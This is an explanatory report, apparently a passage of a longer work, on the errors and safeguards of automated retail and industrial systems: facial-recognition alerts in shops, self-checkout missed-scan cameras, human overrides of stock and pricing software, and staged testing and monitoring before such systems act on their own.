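The 46% fall is larger than the 4% drop in shoplifting that police in England and Wales recorded in the year to March 2026. But it comes from only two stores, so the arrest or departure of a few prolific thieves could account for much of it. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret, because some of those people would not have come back anyway, and others may have returned with their faces covered or gone to another shop.

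Both companies say the software had found the right person before the best-known mistakes at Sainsbury's happened. On 27 January 2026, staff at the Elephant and Castle branch in London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave and took the shopping. According to a report on Newswav, staff had confused Rajah with a listed offender who was in the store at the same time. Some later articles date the incident to September 2025 or February 2026. September can't be right, because Sledge (2026), in *Sainsbury’s rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply*, reported on 23 January that the branch was getting the system that week. Staff had been using it for only a few days when they told Rajah to leave.

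On 6 August, Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, had scanned a trolley of drinks and a loyalty card at the East Dulwich branch and was waiting for staff to approve the alcohol. Two managers refused to serve him, citing an incident earlier that week. On the way out, he saw his own face circled in red on an overhead screen. This seems to conflict with the companies' explanation that the alert concerned someone else, although a system can outline a face on a screen without having matched it to a watchlist.

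Sainsbury's switched off the alerts at East Dulwich and retrained the staff. TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* reports that the system was running there again by October. On 7 November, staff at the Bromley branch ejected Monia Indge, a retired teacher, and banned her from every Sainsbury's. HeadTopics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life*, a summary of a newspaper report, is inconsistent about the cause. It describes an incorrect match by the software, but also quotes Facewatch as saying that the system correctly flagged a known shoplifter. The shoplifter had come in at the same time as Indge, so this was probably the same mistake as in Rajah's case.

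If so, three branches made the same error within ten months, which suggests that the procedure is at fault as well as the individuals. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that an alert can stay on staff devices for up to an hour. In that time the person who triggered it may have moved to another aisle or left, and the manager has to find them from a picture of a face.

A face-matching alert needs two checks. A reviewer at a screen checks whether the person on camera is the person on the watchlist, and an employee in the aisle then has to check whether the customer standing there is the person on camera. Facewatch and Sainsbury's both do the first check, but it does not protect a customer who never triggered the alert from being mistaken for the person who did.

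### What 99.98% accuracy covers

Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the figure covers the two algorithms and the human review, but not what happens after the alert reaches a shop worker's device. It therefore doesn't count what happened to Rajah or Arnold as an error.

The 99.98% figure also means little without knowing what it is a percentage of. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts from January to June 2026. If 99.98% of those alerts were correct, about 59 were wrong. If 99.98% of face scans were correct, there could be far more errors. At that rate, the 226 million scans in the Foodstuffs trial would have produced about 45,000 errors, many times the number of alerts staff received.

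The Foodstuffs figures show that a system can look much more accurate when its errors are counted as a share of scans rather than of alerts. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, 31% of the system's alerts were wrong, but it wrongly flagged only about two scans in a million, so someone could advertise it as 99.9998% accurate.

Facewatch describes the remaining 0.02% as a tolerance band for further checks to filter out before alerts reach staff, not as a true rate of misidentification, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*. But if the figure already includes human review, it is unclear which checks remain. Facewatch used to advertise 99.87%, and the difference could reflect better software or a different way of counting.

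For a shopper, the more useful figure is the share of approaches in which staff confront the wrong person. Facewatch and Sainsbury's call such mistakes exceptional or rare, but have not given a figure. Foodstuffs' evaluator found nine such mistakes in 1,742 alerts. If shops using Facewatch made mistakes at the same rate, 297,433 alerts would have led to about 1,500 wrong approaches in six months. Their rate could be lower, because Facewatch reviews matches before it sends them, or higher, because Sainsbury's relies on one manager rather than two employees. By November, Facewatch was sending about 80,000 alerts a month.

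A buyer should ask a supplier for four numbers from shops like the buyer's: alerts per million scans, the share of alerts that staff confirm, the share of approaches that are wrong, and the share of listed people who walk in without triggering an alert.

### Innocent people on the watchlist

A correct match can still lead to a false accusation, because the software checks only whether two faces belong to the same person, not whether the person on the list ever stole anything.

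In 2025, the discount chain Home Bargains accused a 64-year-old woman of stealing paracetamol worth 39 pence. According to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025), Facewatch added her face to its watchlist without independently checking the shop's claim. Big Brother Watch campaigns against face-matching technology and is supporting the woman's legal complaint, so this is one side's account. Danielle Horan, a customer of the same chain in Manchester, also ended up on the list by mistake.

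Știrile ProTV's *Mai mulți britanici au fost dați afară din magazine*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of a Guardian investigation, describes two more cases. Ian Clayton, a pensioner from Chester, learned only through a formal request for personal data that a shop had wrongly linked him to a theft on an earlier visit. Jennie Sanders was listed for supposedly stealing a bottle of wine from the chain B&M. When she challenged the listing, the shop no longer had any evidence, not even that day's video.

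Staff would have confirmed all these matches however carefully they had compared the photographs. More accurate software would make things worse for a wrongly listed customer, since it would recognise them more reliably. The harm also grows with the number of shops that share the list. Facewatch shares entries among the retailers in an area, so one shop's mistake can trigger alerts about a customer in other shops. At Foodstuffs, each store keeps its own list, which limits the harm but also means a violent offender can go unrecognised at a nearby branch.

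### Which safeguard fixes which mistake

Human checks can protect shoppers from false matches. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts at Foodstuffs were false and only nine false matches got through, staff stopped 98% of false matches, but the records were poor, so the real share could be considerably lower. At Rite Aid, employees who had little training and were told to approach people let many false matches through. Neither check would have helped a customer who never triggered an alert.

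| Mistake | Safeguard that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The shop lists an innocent person | A second employee reviews the evidence before listing; the person can appeal |
| A poor image matches many people | A quality check before listing; removal of images that cause repeated false matches |
| The software matches a stranger | A higher threshold; two reviewers who judge separately |
| Staff approach someone who did not trigger the alert | An alert that shows clothing and location, and expires; a fresh comparison before anyone speaks |
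| The accusation is wrong despite these checks | Discreet observation first; staff who may accept proof of identity and back down |

#### Two reviewers

Two reviewers who look at the same pictures may make the same mistakes, just as two detectors that share a camera may. If each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of false matches will still get past both. The second reviewer may also defer to the first, so each should record a verdict before seeing the other's.

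As with detectors, requiring agreement misses more real matches. The shop may lose some stock if the missed person is a thief, but staff get no warning if that person has assaulted an employee. The shop could still tell staff that a possible match is in the building, as long as nobody approaches the person because of the alert.

#### Expiring alerts and a second look

An alert should expire once staff can no longer tell where the person is. But if it lasts only five minutes, staff lose track of an offender who stays for half an hour. The software could renew the alert whenever another camera picks up the same person and close it when they leave, but this would require more tracking inside the shop and intrude further on privacy.

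Facewatch is developing alerts that show distinguishing features such as clothing or bags. These would help most when two customers come in together, as apparently happened in Bromley. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman staff stopped because the system had identified the people walking in behind her. Before speaking to anyone, the employee should compare the customer with the full camera image from the alert, not the watchlist photo, which may be two years old.

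#### Watching before confronting

At East Dulwich, managers who watched for a minute would have seen that the customer had scanned a full trolley of shopping and a loyalty card. That doesn't prove innocence, but it should have made them recheck the alert. Staff have to watch discreetly. Before Sanders learned why she was on the list, a B&M guard told her he had to follow her around the shop to make sure she didn't steal, which she found humiliating.

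Scarlatti attributed about half of the fall in serious harm at Foodstuffs to early approaches, so a shop that only watches might lose much of that benefit. Watching someone's behaviour also won't show that they are breaking a trespass notice, because being in the shop is the offence. A sensible policy would be to watch suspected thieves, and to approach early only when the person has a record of violence and two reviewers have confirmed the match. Even then, staff should first ask about the person's identity, not order them to leave.

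According to the companies, the software was right in all three Sainsbury's cases and people made the mistakes. A gate that closed automatically in front of a matched face would have stopped the person who triggered the alert, but it would also have stopped everyone whom a shop had wrongly listed or the software had wrongly matched. Staff would then have had to sort out each mistake at the door, in public.

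#### A route to appeal

An appeal can prevent another false accusation, but appealing is often difficult. Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* reports that Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to show that he wasn't on its list. Clayton rang the number on the shop's poster and reached a recording that told callers to send an email. Facewatch told TechRadar that it is responsible for its technology and processes, while retailers are responsible for how their staff treat customers, so a customer who doesn't know which of them made the mistake can't tell whom to ask.

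Foodstuffs has a more developed process. Customers can ask whether they are on a store's list and request removal by email. Each store must record why it agreed or refused, and it reviews its whole list every quarter for poor images and repeated false matches. But a removal request is supposed to give the date and time of the incident and describe what happened, which someone who wasn't there can't do.

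A shop should give anyone it turns away a written reference to the alert and the name of someone who can correct it. That person should check the original video as well as the watchlist photo, and reply within a few days. If the shop no longer has evidence of the offence, it should delete the watchlist entry, because the customer would otherwise have no way to disprove it.

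## Self-checkout pauses and automatic stock orders

A face-matching alert has no effect until an employee approaches someone, but other shop systems already act without waiting for staff. Self-checkouts interrupt shoppers who seem to have missed scanning an item, stock systems order groceries, and pricing software marks down clothes. Most of their mistakes are small and easy to reverse, so the case for letting them act automatically is much stronger than the case for automatically ejecting a customer.

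### How a camera infers a missed scan

Self-checkout software uses a camera to compare the movements of the shopper's hands and items with the till's record of scans. If an item goes into the bag without a matching scan, the software treats this as a missed scan, but it can't recognise whether it was theft. HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020) describes this method in the system that the Irish company Everseen supplied to Walmart.

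The comparison can produce false alarms and can also miss unscanned items. If the software matches a scan to the wrong movement, it may flag an item as unscanned when it is already on the bill. If a shopper holds two identical tins together and scans one, the camera may record a single movement that matches the single scan, so the software doesn't flag the second tin.

Many self-checkouts use an older method, in which the till stores each product's expected weight and pauses when the weight in the bagging area doesn't match. The scale can detect the second tin, but a handbag placed on it can also stop the sale.

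Some losses get past both methods. If a shopper weighs grapes and selects carrots on the screen, the till has an entry for every item and the weight is correct, so the software has to recognise the fruit to catch the switch. In a walkaway, the shopper scans everything and leaves without paying, sometimes after a card payment has failed. Most missed-scan detection can't catch that, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store.

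### How much a missed scan costs

The most detailed figures come from a 2026 study of 39 retailers by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist, for the industry group ECR Retail Loss. The University of Leicester published these results:

| Loss | Share of self-checkout transactions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 |
| Wrong product selected on screen | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 |
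| Walkaway | Much rarer than missed scans | €88 |

Missed scans are far more common than defects on most production lines, so a checkout camera can have fairly high precision. Suppose it catches 80% of transactions with a missed scan and wrongly flags 1% of the others. By the earlier formula, its precision would be 45% if shoppers miss a scan in 1% of transactions, and 80% if they miss one in 4.8%. Everseen declined to tell HuffPost whether it knew how often its system made mistakes.

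A missed scan costs only €2.50, which also limits how much is worth spending on a response. If a response costs *C* whether or not the detection is real, and always recovers the item when it is, it pays for itself only when the probability that the detection is real exceeds *C* / €2.50. A prompt that wastes five cents' worth of people's time needs a probability above 2%. Two minutes of an attendant's time at €15 an hour costs 50 cents, which raises the threshold to 20%. If freezing the till costs €1.50 because it also holds up the queue, the threshold is 60%.

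Nobody knows how many missed scans are theft. Estimates from retailers in Hopkins's study range from 6% to 80%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told Convenience Store that most of the loss comes from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes", but the estimates vary too much to confirm this. Deliberate and accidental missed scans look the same on camera, so the system's first response should suit an honest shopper.

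### Five ways to respond

| Response | If the detection is wrong | If the shopper is stealing |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen prompt | The shopper loses a few seconds or scans an item twice | The shopper can scan the item or ignore the prompt |
| Replay on the screen | The shopper can see that nothing was missed | The shopper learns what the camera saw |
| Call to staff | An employee checks the shopping | An employee has to deal with a possible thief |
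| Frozen till | The shopper waits for an employee | The shopper can't pay but can still walk out |
| Locked exit gate | The shopper can't leave until someone opens it | The shopper has difficulty leaving with the goods |

Prompts have the best results so far. In Hopkins's study, shoppers corrected themselves in more than 80% of cases after a prompt to check or rescan an item. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* reports that the company's own prompts resolve over 80% of missed scans without staff.

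However, a high rate of correction doesn't prove that the prompts were right. A shopper who has already scanned an item may scan it again when prompted and pay twice, and the software could record this as a success. A shop should check a sample of video and receipts to see how many prompts led shoppers to pay for an item they had missed and how many led to a duplicate charge.

A replay makes such mistakes easier to notice because the shopper can see what the system flagged. Tesco introduced replays for shoppers at some of its British stores in 2025. The equipment maker Diebold Nixdorf sells a system that alerts the shopper on screen and sends a short video clip to the attendant, who can dismiss an obvious mistake without walking over. Other customers may see a replay, so the screen should face the shopper and the wording should be neutral.

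Retailers and shop employees have different views of the weight checks that can freeze a self-checkout. Beck's *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) surveyed 93 retailers, mostly through their loss prevention staff. Weight checks were the most common control on fixed self-checkouts, and respondents also rated them the most effective. But ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) surveyed more than 6,000 employees, who said they had to deal with weight alerts many times an hour and asked for more reliable checks. Everseen, whose cameras compete with weight sensors, helped fund both surveys, so the sensors' good rating in the first survey goes against its interests.

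Exit gates address walkaways, a different kind of loss. One retailer in Hopkins's study reported 28% fewer walkaways after installing them. A gate that opens when someone scans a paid receipt only has to check that a payment went through, which is easier than interpreting a hand movement. It will still hold up a customer who has dropped the receipt. A gate that locked when a camera flagged a possible missed scan would detain people on a guess, usually over a few euros. Any gate also has to open in an emergency, regardless of the software's output.

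Hopkins's study also found that missed-scan detection reduced losses by 9%, while personal display monitors, which show shoppers a live picture of themselves, reduced them by 12%. These figures may come from different shops, so they don't prove that the monitors work better. But 9% is surprisingly little if four in five shoppers correct their mistakes when prompted. Either the cameras miss many unscanned items, or much of the loss comes from other causes, such as walkaways, which each cost as much as 35 missed scans.

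### Walmart employees and Everseen

According to Engadget (2019), Walmart's early system for detecting missed scans notified attendants first so that they could step in, and the company confirmed that year that it was using the system in more than 1,000 stores. By February 2020, more than 2,000 stores had Everseen's system, and Walmart was removing many of its weight sensors.

That spring, HuffPost obtained emails in which corporate employees discussed how the system flagged legitimate scans and sent staff to customers who didn't need help. The employees wondered whether to shut the system down. During the pandemic, the unnecessary visits also brought staff and customers physically closer, and one of the employees told HuffPost that the errors were "no longer just an annoyance" but a health issue.

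A group of employees at Walmart's head office also made a video to show that the system could miss thefts. Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue* reports that they scanned pairs of identical items as one and took about $100 worth of goods in the demonstration without setting off an alert.

Walmart spokesman Scott Pope told Fox Business that the company regularly assessed its technology, had recently improved the system and was confident that it met Walmart's standards. He said employees could ask customers to step back while fixing a problem. Another spokesperson told HuffPost that, based on the data Walmart had evaluated, the system was not a problem, and that staff often had to approach customers for other reasons, such as a faulty coupon.

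The emails are good evidence that false alarms were frequent enough to worry people inside the company. The video proves that a known trick could defeat the system, but a staged test can't show how often real shoppers used it. Walmart didn't publish the share of alerts that were false, which would have settled the matter. The dispute is also more than six years old, so it is weak evidence of how accurate today's software is. Its main lesson is that the customer should be asked to look in the bag first, because every false alarm took an employee's time and embarrassed a customer before anyone had done that.

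### Letting the shopper correct the error first

Attendants have little time to spare. In ECR Retail Loss's survey, 59% usually worked alone, and 63% either couldn't cope with the number of machines they supervised or could cope only when the shop was quiet. They also had to check ages and remove security tags many times an hour.

Suppose one attendant supervises eight machines, each serving 20 customers an hour. With the hypothetical error rates used above, a system that always alerts staff would call the attendant three to eight times an hour. If shoppers resolved 80% of these cases after a prompt, the attendant would get one call every 40 to 100 minutes. Everseen reports a smaller benefit from its system, a 30% reduction in staff interventions of all kinds.

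Prompts may also prevent arguments, because a message that an item may not have scanned lets both an honest shopper and a nervous thief scan it without an attendant confronting them. About a third of the attendants in the survey said that violence or verbal abuse occurred at least weekly, and those with more machines reported it more often.

The objection is that prompts warn thieves. A thief can scan an item if prompted and keep it if not, and so learn which movements the camera misses. Some retailers in Hopkins's study expect shoppers to adapt by stacking products, switching barcodes or making payments fail. This costs the shop money, but only €2.50 per missed scan, and the shop can send an employee if the same transaction sets off several prompts.

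Suppliers now sell this kind of gradual response. Everseen describes a prompt on the screen, an audio alert, and a message to a checkout manager when the shopper needs help. Kroger's system also alerts an employee only when the prompt fails. A sensible sequence would start with a prompt, then show a replay, and then call someone. The shopper should be able to keep scanning other items during these steps. If the problem is still unresolved when the shopper tries to pay, the till can hold the payment until an employee arrives, with a time limit so that an unanswered call doesn't leave an honest customer stuck.

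Walkaways need a different approach because the shopper may have left before anyone can show them a prompt. A loud signal when a payment fails would help people who believe they have paid. ECR Retail Loss (2025) asks retailers whether their store leaders treat walkaways as a preventable fault in the process or only as dishonesty.

### How many Just Walk Out purchases people checked

Amazon's Just Walk Out removes the checkout. Cameras and other sensors record what shoppers take from the shelves, and the system charges them after they leave. Billing is the automatic action here, though people dispute how automatic it was.

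The technology news site The Information reported in May 2023 that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on Just Walk Out as of mid-2022. They labelled images and video to train the model and double-checked some transactions. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the report also said that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales at that time, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50. The story attracted little attention until it spread widely online in April 2024, as The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* recounts.

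Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged that they labelled video and validated some transactions. Its spokesman Nathan Strauss said that labelling was their main job and that they looked at only "a small minority" of visits, when the system couldn't determine what a shopper had taken, Entrepreneur reports. The company also denied that the technology relied on people watching shoppers from afar, according to *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*.

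The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The 700 figure describes mid-2022, and Amazon made its statement almost two years later, when the system may have needed less help. If some sales needed several reviews, 700 reviews could also have covered far fewer than 700 sales. But even at a few reviews per sale, people would have checked more than "a small minority" of the 2022 sales, and Amazon did not publish its own rate. The Information did not report the popular claim that remote cashiers watched every shopper live.

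Human review suited this system because shoppers received their receipts by email after leaving, so a reviewer could correct a bill without making anyone wait at a till. Cost is the bigger concern for a buyer. A system that needs 700 reviews per 1,000 sales requires at least 14 times as much review work as one that meets the target. A buyer should ask what share of transactions a person checks, and whether this happens before or after the customer pays.

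### When people overrule stock and price systems

A missed scan also leaves an error in the stock record, because the unscanned tin is still recorded as on the shelf. Automatic ordering systems forecast sales, subtract the recorded stock and order the difference, so the error may make them reorder too late. A manager can often change the order quantity.

Stock and pricing decisions provide better evidence about overrides than checkout alerts do. The computer stores both the recommendation and the final decision, and later sales figures show how the decision turned out.

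#### Store managers who knew about the shelves

Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied orders for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five branches of a supermarket chain. Store managers regularly moved the system's recommended orders from busy days to quieter ones. They were considering the labour needed to unpack deliveries and fill shelves, which the system did not account for.

In this case the overrides were a sign that the software was missing something. The researchers built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers did while keeping a similar amount of stock. The rate of overrides alone would not have shown this, so someone had to notice that the overrides followed a pattern and look for the reason.

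#### Merchants who kept old parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a stricter test at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool identified parts to remove from particular stores, and the company's merchants could overrule it. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest. The comparison therefore measures how the overrides affected profit.

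Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profits on parts whose sales were still growing but reduced profits on mature and declining ones. A likely explanation is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant knows. On this evidence, the retailer would do better to let the tool remove old parts automatically and ask merchants about new ones than to apply one policy to all parts.

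#### Zara managers who wanted to sell everything

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. Each week, software forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, and each country's manager made the final decision. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

Managers often ignored the system's recommendations after the wider launch. In the winter 2010 sales, they accepted 61.0% of recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries with franchises. One common override was to cut a price that the system had recommended leaving unchanged.

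Before the software arrived, managers had cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and many apparently still did. Each extra week the stock would last made an override about one percentage point more likely. Selling everything feels like success even when charging more and having some clothes left over would bring in more money. The managers' pay depended on revenue, so poor incentives don't explain the habit.

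When the workload was heavier, with more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops overrode the system more often, while franchise managers did so slightly less often.

In 2011 Zara added a figure to the screen showing managers their revenue relative to the original value of their stock. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers accepted the recommendations. In 2012 it added the same figure for the previous year, and franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers of Zara's own shops. The first figure probably meant little to them until they could compare it with the previous year's. Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

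The study doesn't measure how much money each override made or lost, and an acceptance rate is as ambiguous as factory inspectors' override rates. Some of the rejected prices may have been wrong, since a manager can know about a local holiday or trend that the software missed. The pilot and the continued use of the old rule together make it likely that most overrides lost money, but they don't prove it.

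#### Limits on automatic prices

Prices still need supervision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Someone approving every price might have noticed these errors, but a rule that blocks any price below cost or above a multiple of last week's could also have stopped them. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices while managers monitor them and can step in, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. Adding fixed limits to this arrangement would let managers concentrate on the products they know something about.

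### From stock decisions to alerts about people

Methods from the ordering and pricing studies could help with checkout alerts. If attendants keep dismissing alerts about one bulky product, the shop should find out why, as the supermarket researchers did with orders. The camera may be unable to see the barcode, for example. A shop can also copy the car-parts experiment by randomly choosing which suspected missed scans lead to a prompt and which go straight to an attendant, then comparing the goods recovered, duplicate charges and waiting times. A mistake in either group delays a customer by a minute or two.

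Running the same experiment with accusations of theft would be wrong because the shop's accounts leave out most of the harm to a wrongly accused shopper. A rise in average profit therefore can't justify removing an employee's power to reject a theft alert.

The shop also learns less from its decisions about people. Sales figures eventually show whether a price was too high, but if an attendant dismisses an alert and the shopper leaves, the shop may never find out whether the bag contained an unpaid item. Zara had good reason to want its managers to follow the system more often, but a shop that set its guards the same goal would discourage them from rejecting mistaken alerts, and sales figures would not reveal the harm.

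## Trying out, extending and withdrawing permission to act

A shop that randomly varies how its checkouts respond to missed scans gathers the evidence it needs to decide whether to give the system more or less permission to act. Any site can gather such evidence in steps, starting with a system that only monitors and extending its permission for one kind of detection at a time.

### Five steps from watching to acting

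In shadow mode, the system records what it would have done but doesn't alert staff or act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to building AI controllers, puts this step after tests on stored data and in simulation, and before a limited release. It allows full use only once the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to roll back to an earlier version.

Suppose a packing line jams about 12 times a week, and the factory wants a camera system to stop the conveyor at the first sign of a jam. The existing overload switch, which stops the motor only after some damage, stays in place throughout.

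| Step | What the system does | Pass mark for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records when it would have stopped the conveyor | In five weeks, it detects all 60 jams and would have caused at most one false stop |
| Flag | Alerts the operator | Alerts stay within the operator's budget, and staff record the outcome of each one |
| Confirm-first action | Proposes a stop | Operators answer 95% of proposals in time and reject nine in ten false ones planted as a test |
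| Action with veto | Stops after five seconds unless the operator cancels | Five more weeks with at most one false stop, and a check for people before every restart |
| Automatic action | Stops at once, for the products and speeds in the trial | None; it keeps this permission until a withdrawal rule applies |

Shadow mode measures the model's errors without risk, but it can't show how staff will respond or whether the conveyor will restart safely. Once staff receive alerts, their reactions also affect the record. An operator who straightens a crooked box after an alert may prevent the jam that would have proved the alert right.

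Managers should write down the pass marks before they see any results. *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in medicine factories from PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, requires an expert in the process to approve the criteria before testing starts. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to measure how well its human inspectors perform first. The EU's medicines regulator, EMA, was still collecting expert opinion on the draft in mid-2026. The guidance covers only medicines, but both rules would suit any factory.

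*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting AI agents separate permission for each skill. An agent gains more autonomy in a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and loses it automatically when the quality of its work falls. A factory could likewise let its camera system stop the line for jams but only alert staff to torn labels.

Some detections can't go through every step because there are only seconds to act, so the factory might go straight from flagging parts to diverting them into a recheck bin. Other detections should never reach the last step. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), a paper on defending industrial networks, requires human approval for high-impact actions unless someone has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

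Delaying permission to act also costs money. If an earlier stop would save $500 per jam, five weeks in shadow mode cost the packing line $30,000. A shorter trial makes sense when a wrong action does little harm and can be reversed, such as a prompt to rescan an item.

### Testing on later data from the same site

As the Siemens models showed, a good result on shuffled data may not last, so the trial has to use production data collected after the training data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) found the same problem in electricity networks. The neural network that made the most use of patterns over time scored 0.99 out of 1 on shuffled data but 0.87 when the test kept the data in time order, the largest drop among the models.

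One later period may be unusually hard or easy. In the same study, another model averaged 0.88 over eight tests on later data but scored 0.80 on a single split. A factory should therefore report each week of a trial separately.

Results from another site are a poor substitute, because even small differences between images can change which model works best. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) compared 19 anomaly detectors on photographs of shiny metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The detectors learned only from images of good parts and had to recognise anything unusual. The team divided 1,224 images, 94 showing defects, into three groups by colour and scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how well it identified both good and defective parts.

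| Detector | Colour group 1 | Colour group 2 | Colour group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.872 | 0.760 | 0.716 |
| PatchCore | 0.817 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| CFlow | 0.863 | 0.170 | 0.721 |

CFlow came second of the 19 in the first group and last in the second. Converting the images to greyscale cut its score by 0.44 in the first group and raised it by 0.56 in the second. The results were less stable than those usually reported for MVTec AD, a standard set of test images with cleaner backgrounds.

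Part of this instability may be chance, since the test sets contained only 17, 10 and 21 defective images. A detector that caught 9 of 10 defects in a test could have a true catch rate from about 55% to almost 100%. The study also split the images within each colour group without regard to time, so it did not test for drift.

The training images may have been part of the problem too. Szklarzewski and colleagues looked for supposedly good images that at least six detectors flagged as abnormal, and retrained the detectors without them. PatchCore's score in the second group rose from 0.500 to 0.764, but another detector's score in the third group fell from 0.686 to 0.360. An expert should therefore check such images before anyone deletes them. The laboratory has begun trying out an inspection tool based on this work, but its inspectors still decide whether to accept or reject each part.

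### How many cases a pass mark needs

By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, if a system makes no errors in 300 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. A system with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A test that allows some errors needs more cases to establish the same limit.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show an error rate below 1% |
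|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The shortest test often fails good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the 300-case test 26% of the time but the 775-case test only 1% of the time. The factory has to choose a row in advance, because starting with 300 cases and extending the test after each error would give a bad system several chances to pass.

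The same method gives the pass marks for the packing line. Detecting all 60 jams shows that the system misses fewer than 5%, and one false stop in five weeks shows that it averages less than one a week.

Which items count as cases depends on the error being measured. For the slip rate, only defective items count. If 1% of flagged circuit boards are defective, inspectors need to examine about 30,000 flagged boards to find 300 defective ones. In shadow mode this adds no inspection work, because inspectors still examine every flagged board.

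The cases must also be independent. Three hundred boards with the same fault from one bad batch may provide little more evidence than one board would. PIC/S also wants enough cases in each subgroup, such as each product or type of defect. If 300 clean cases are spread evenly over three products, they show only that the error rate for each product is below about 3%.

### Random checks of cleared items

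Once the model clears boards by itself, inspectors have to choose which cleared boards to check. Suppose 10,000 flagged boards include 100 defects, and the model clears about 6,600 boards, 10 of them defective. The slip rate is 10%, but only one cleared board in 660 is defective. If production continues at this rate, an inspector needs about 2,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding even one slipped defect. (About 1,700 are enough for a single batch of 6,600, because the inspector never draws the same board twice.)

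Those 2,000 checks offset 30% of the work the model saved. Inspectors still don't have to check 4,600 of the 10,000 boards, so the project may remain worthwhile. If the factory checks only 2% of cleared boards, it will need about 150,000 flagged boards to complete 2,000 checks, and it will keep missing defects in the meantime.

Even 2,000 checks that found no defects would show only that the slip rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 20,000 checks, three times the number of boards the model cleared. A smaller test is to run the model on 300 stored images of defective boards, none of them used in training. If it clears none, the slip rate for defects like those is below about 1%. The factory needs random checks too, because they might find a kind of crack that nobody has seen yet, which stored images can't include.

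Pfab and Rothering call random sampling a naive approach and suggest looking for smarter ones. Staff could concentrate on the boards that the model came closest to holding back. If eight of the ten missed defects were among the 1,000 closest boards, checking about 310 of those would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Some checks should still cover all cleared boards, because a model can clear a new kind of defect with high confidence.

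### What to monitor and log

A site can check some warning signs every day without extra inspection. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* recommends investigating any sudden change in the share of items a model flags. The paper also recommends replacing the reference images on a schedule, because new yarn and dye change how normal carpet looks. A site should also track false stops, unanswered requests, overrides and image brightness separately for each device.

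Staff can measure the error rate directly only by checking items. In *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), experts label a set of solar-panel images to measure it, and the results can trigger retraining. A 95% test applied to such results every week will give two or three false warnings a year even if nothing has changed.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that avoids this. It estimates the model's average error since the start of use, and raises an alarm only when a cautiously low estimate exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The factory sets a limit on the chance of ever getting a false alarm, and that limit holds however often anyone looks at the results. To reduce the number of human checks, a second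 model guesses the right answers for unchecked items, and the method uses the checked items to correct that model's bias.

With this method, a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 5%, and the factory tolerates a rise of one percentage point, to 2%. The average since the start would not pass 2% for another 34 days, even if inspectors checked every item. A factory should restart the average after each update or product change, and apply a separate rule to errors from the past few days.

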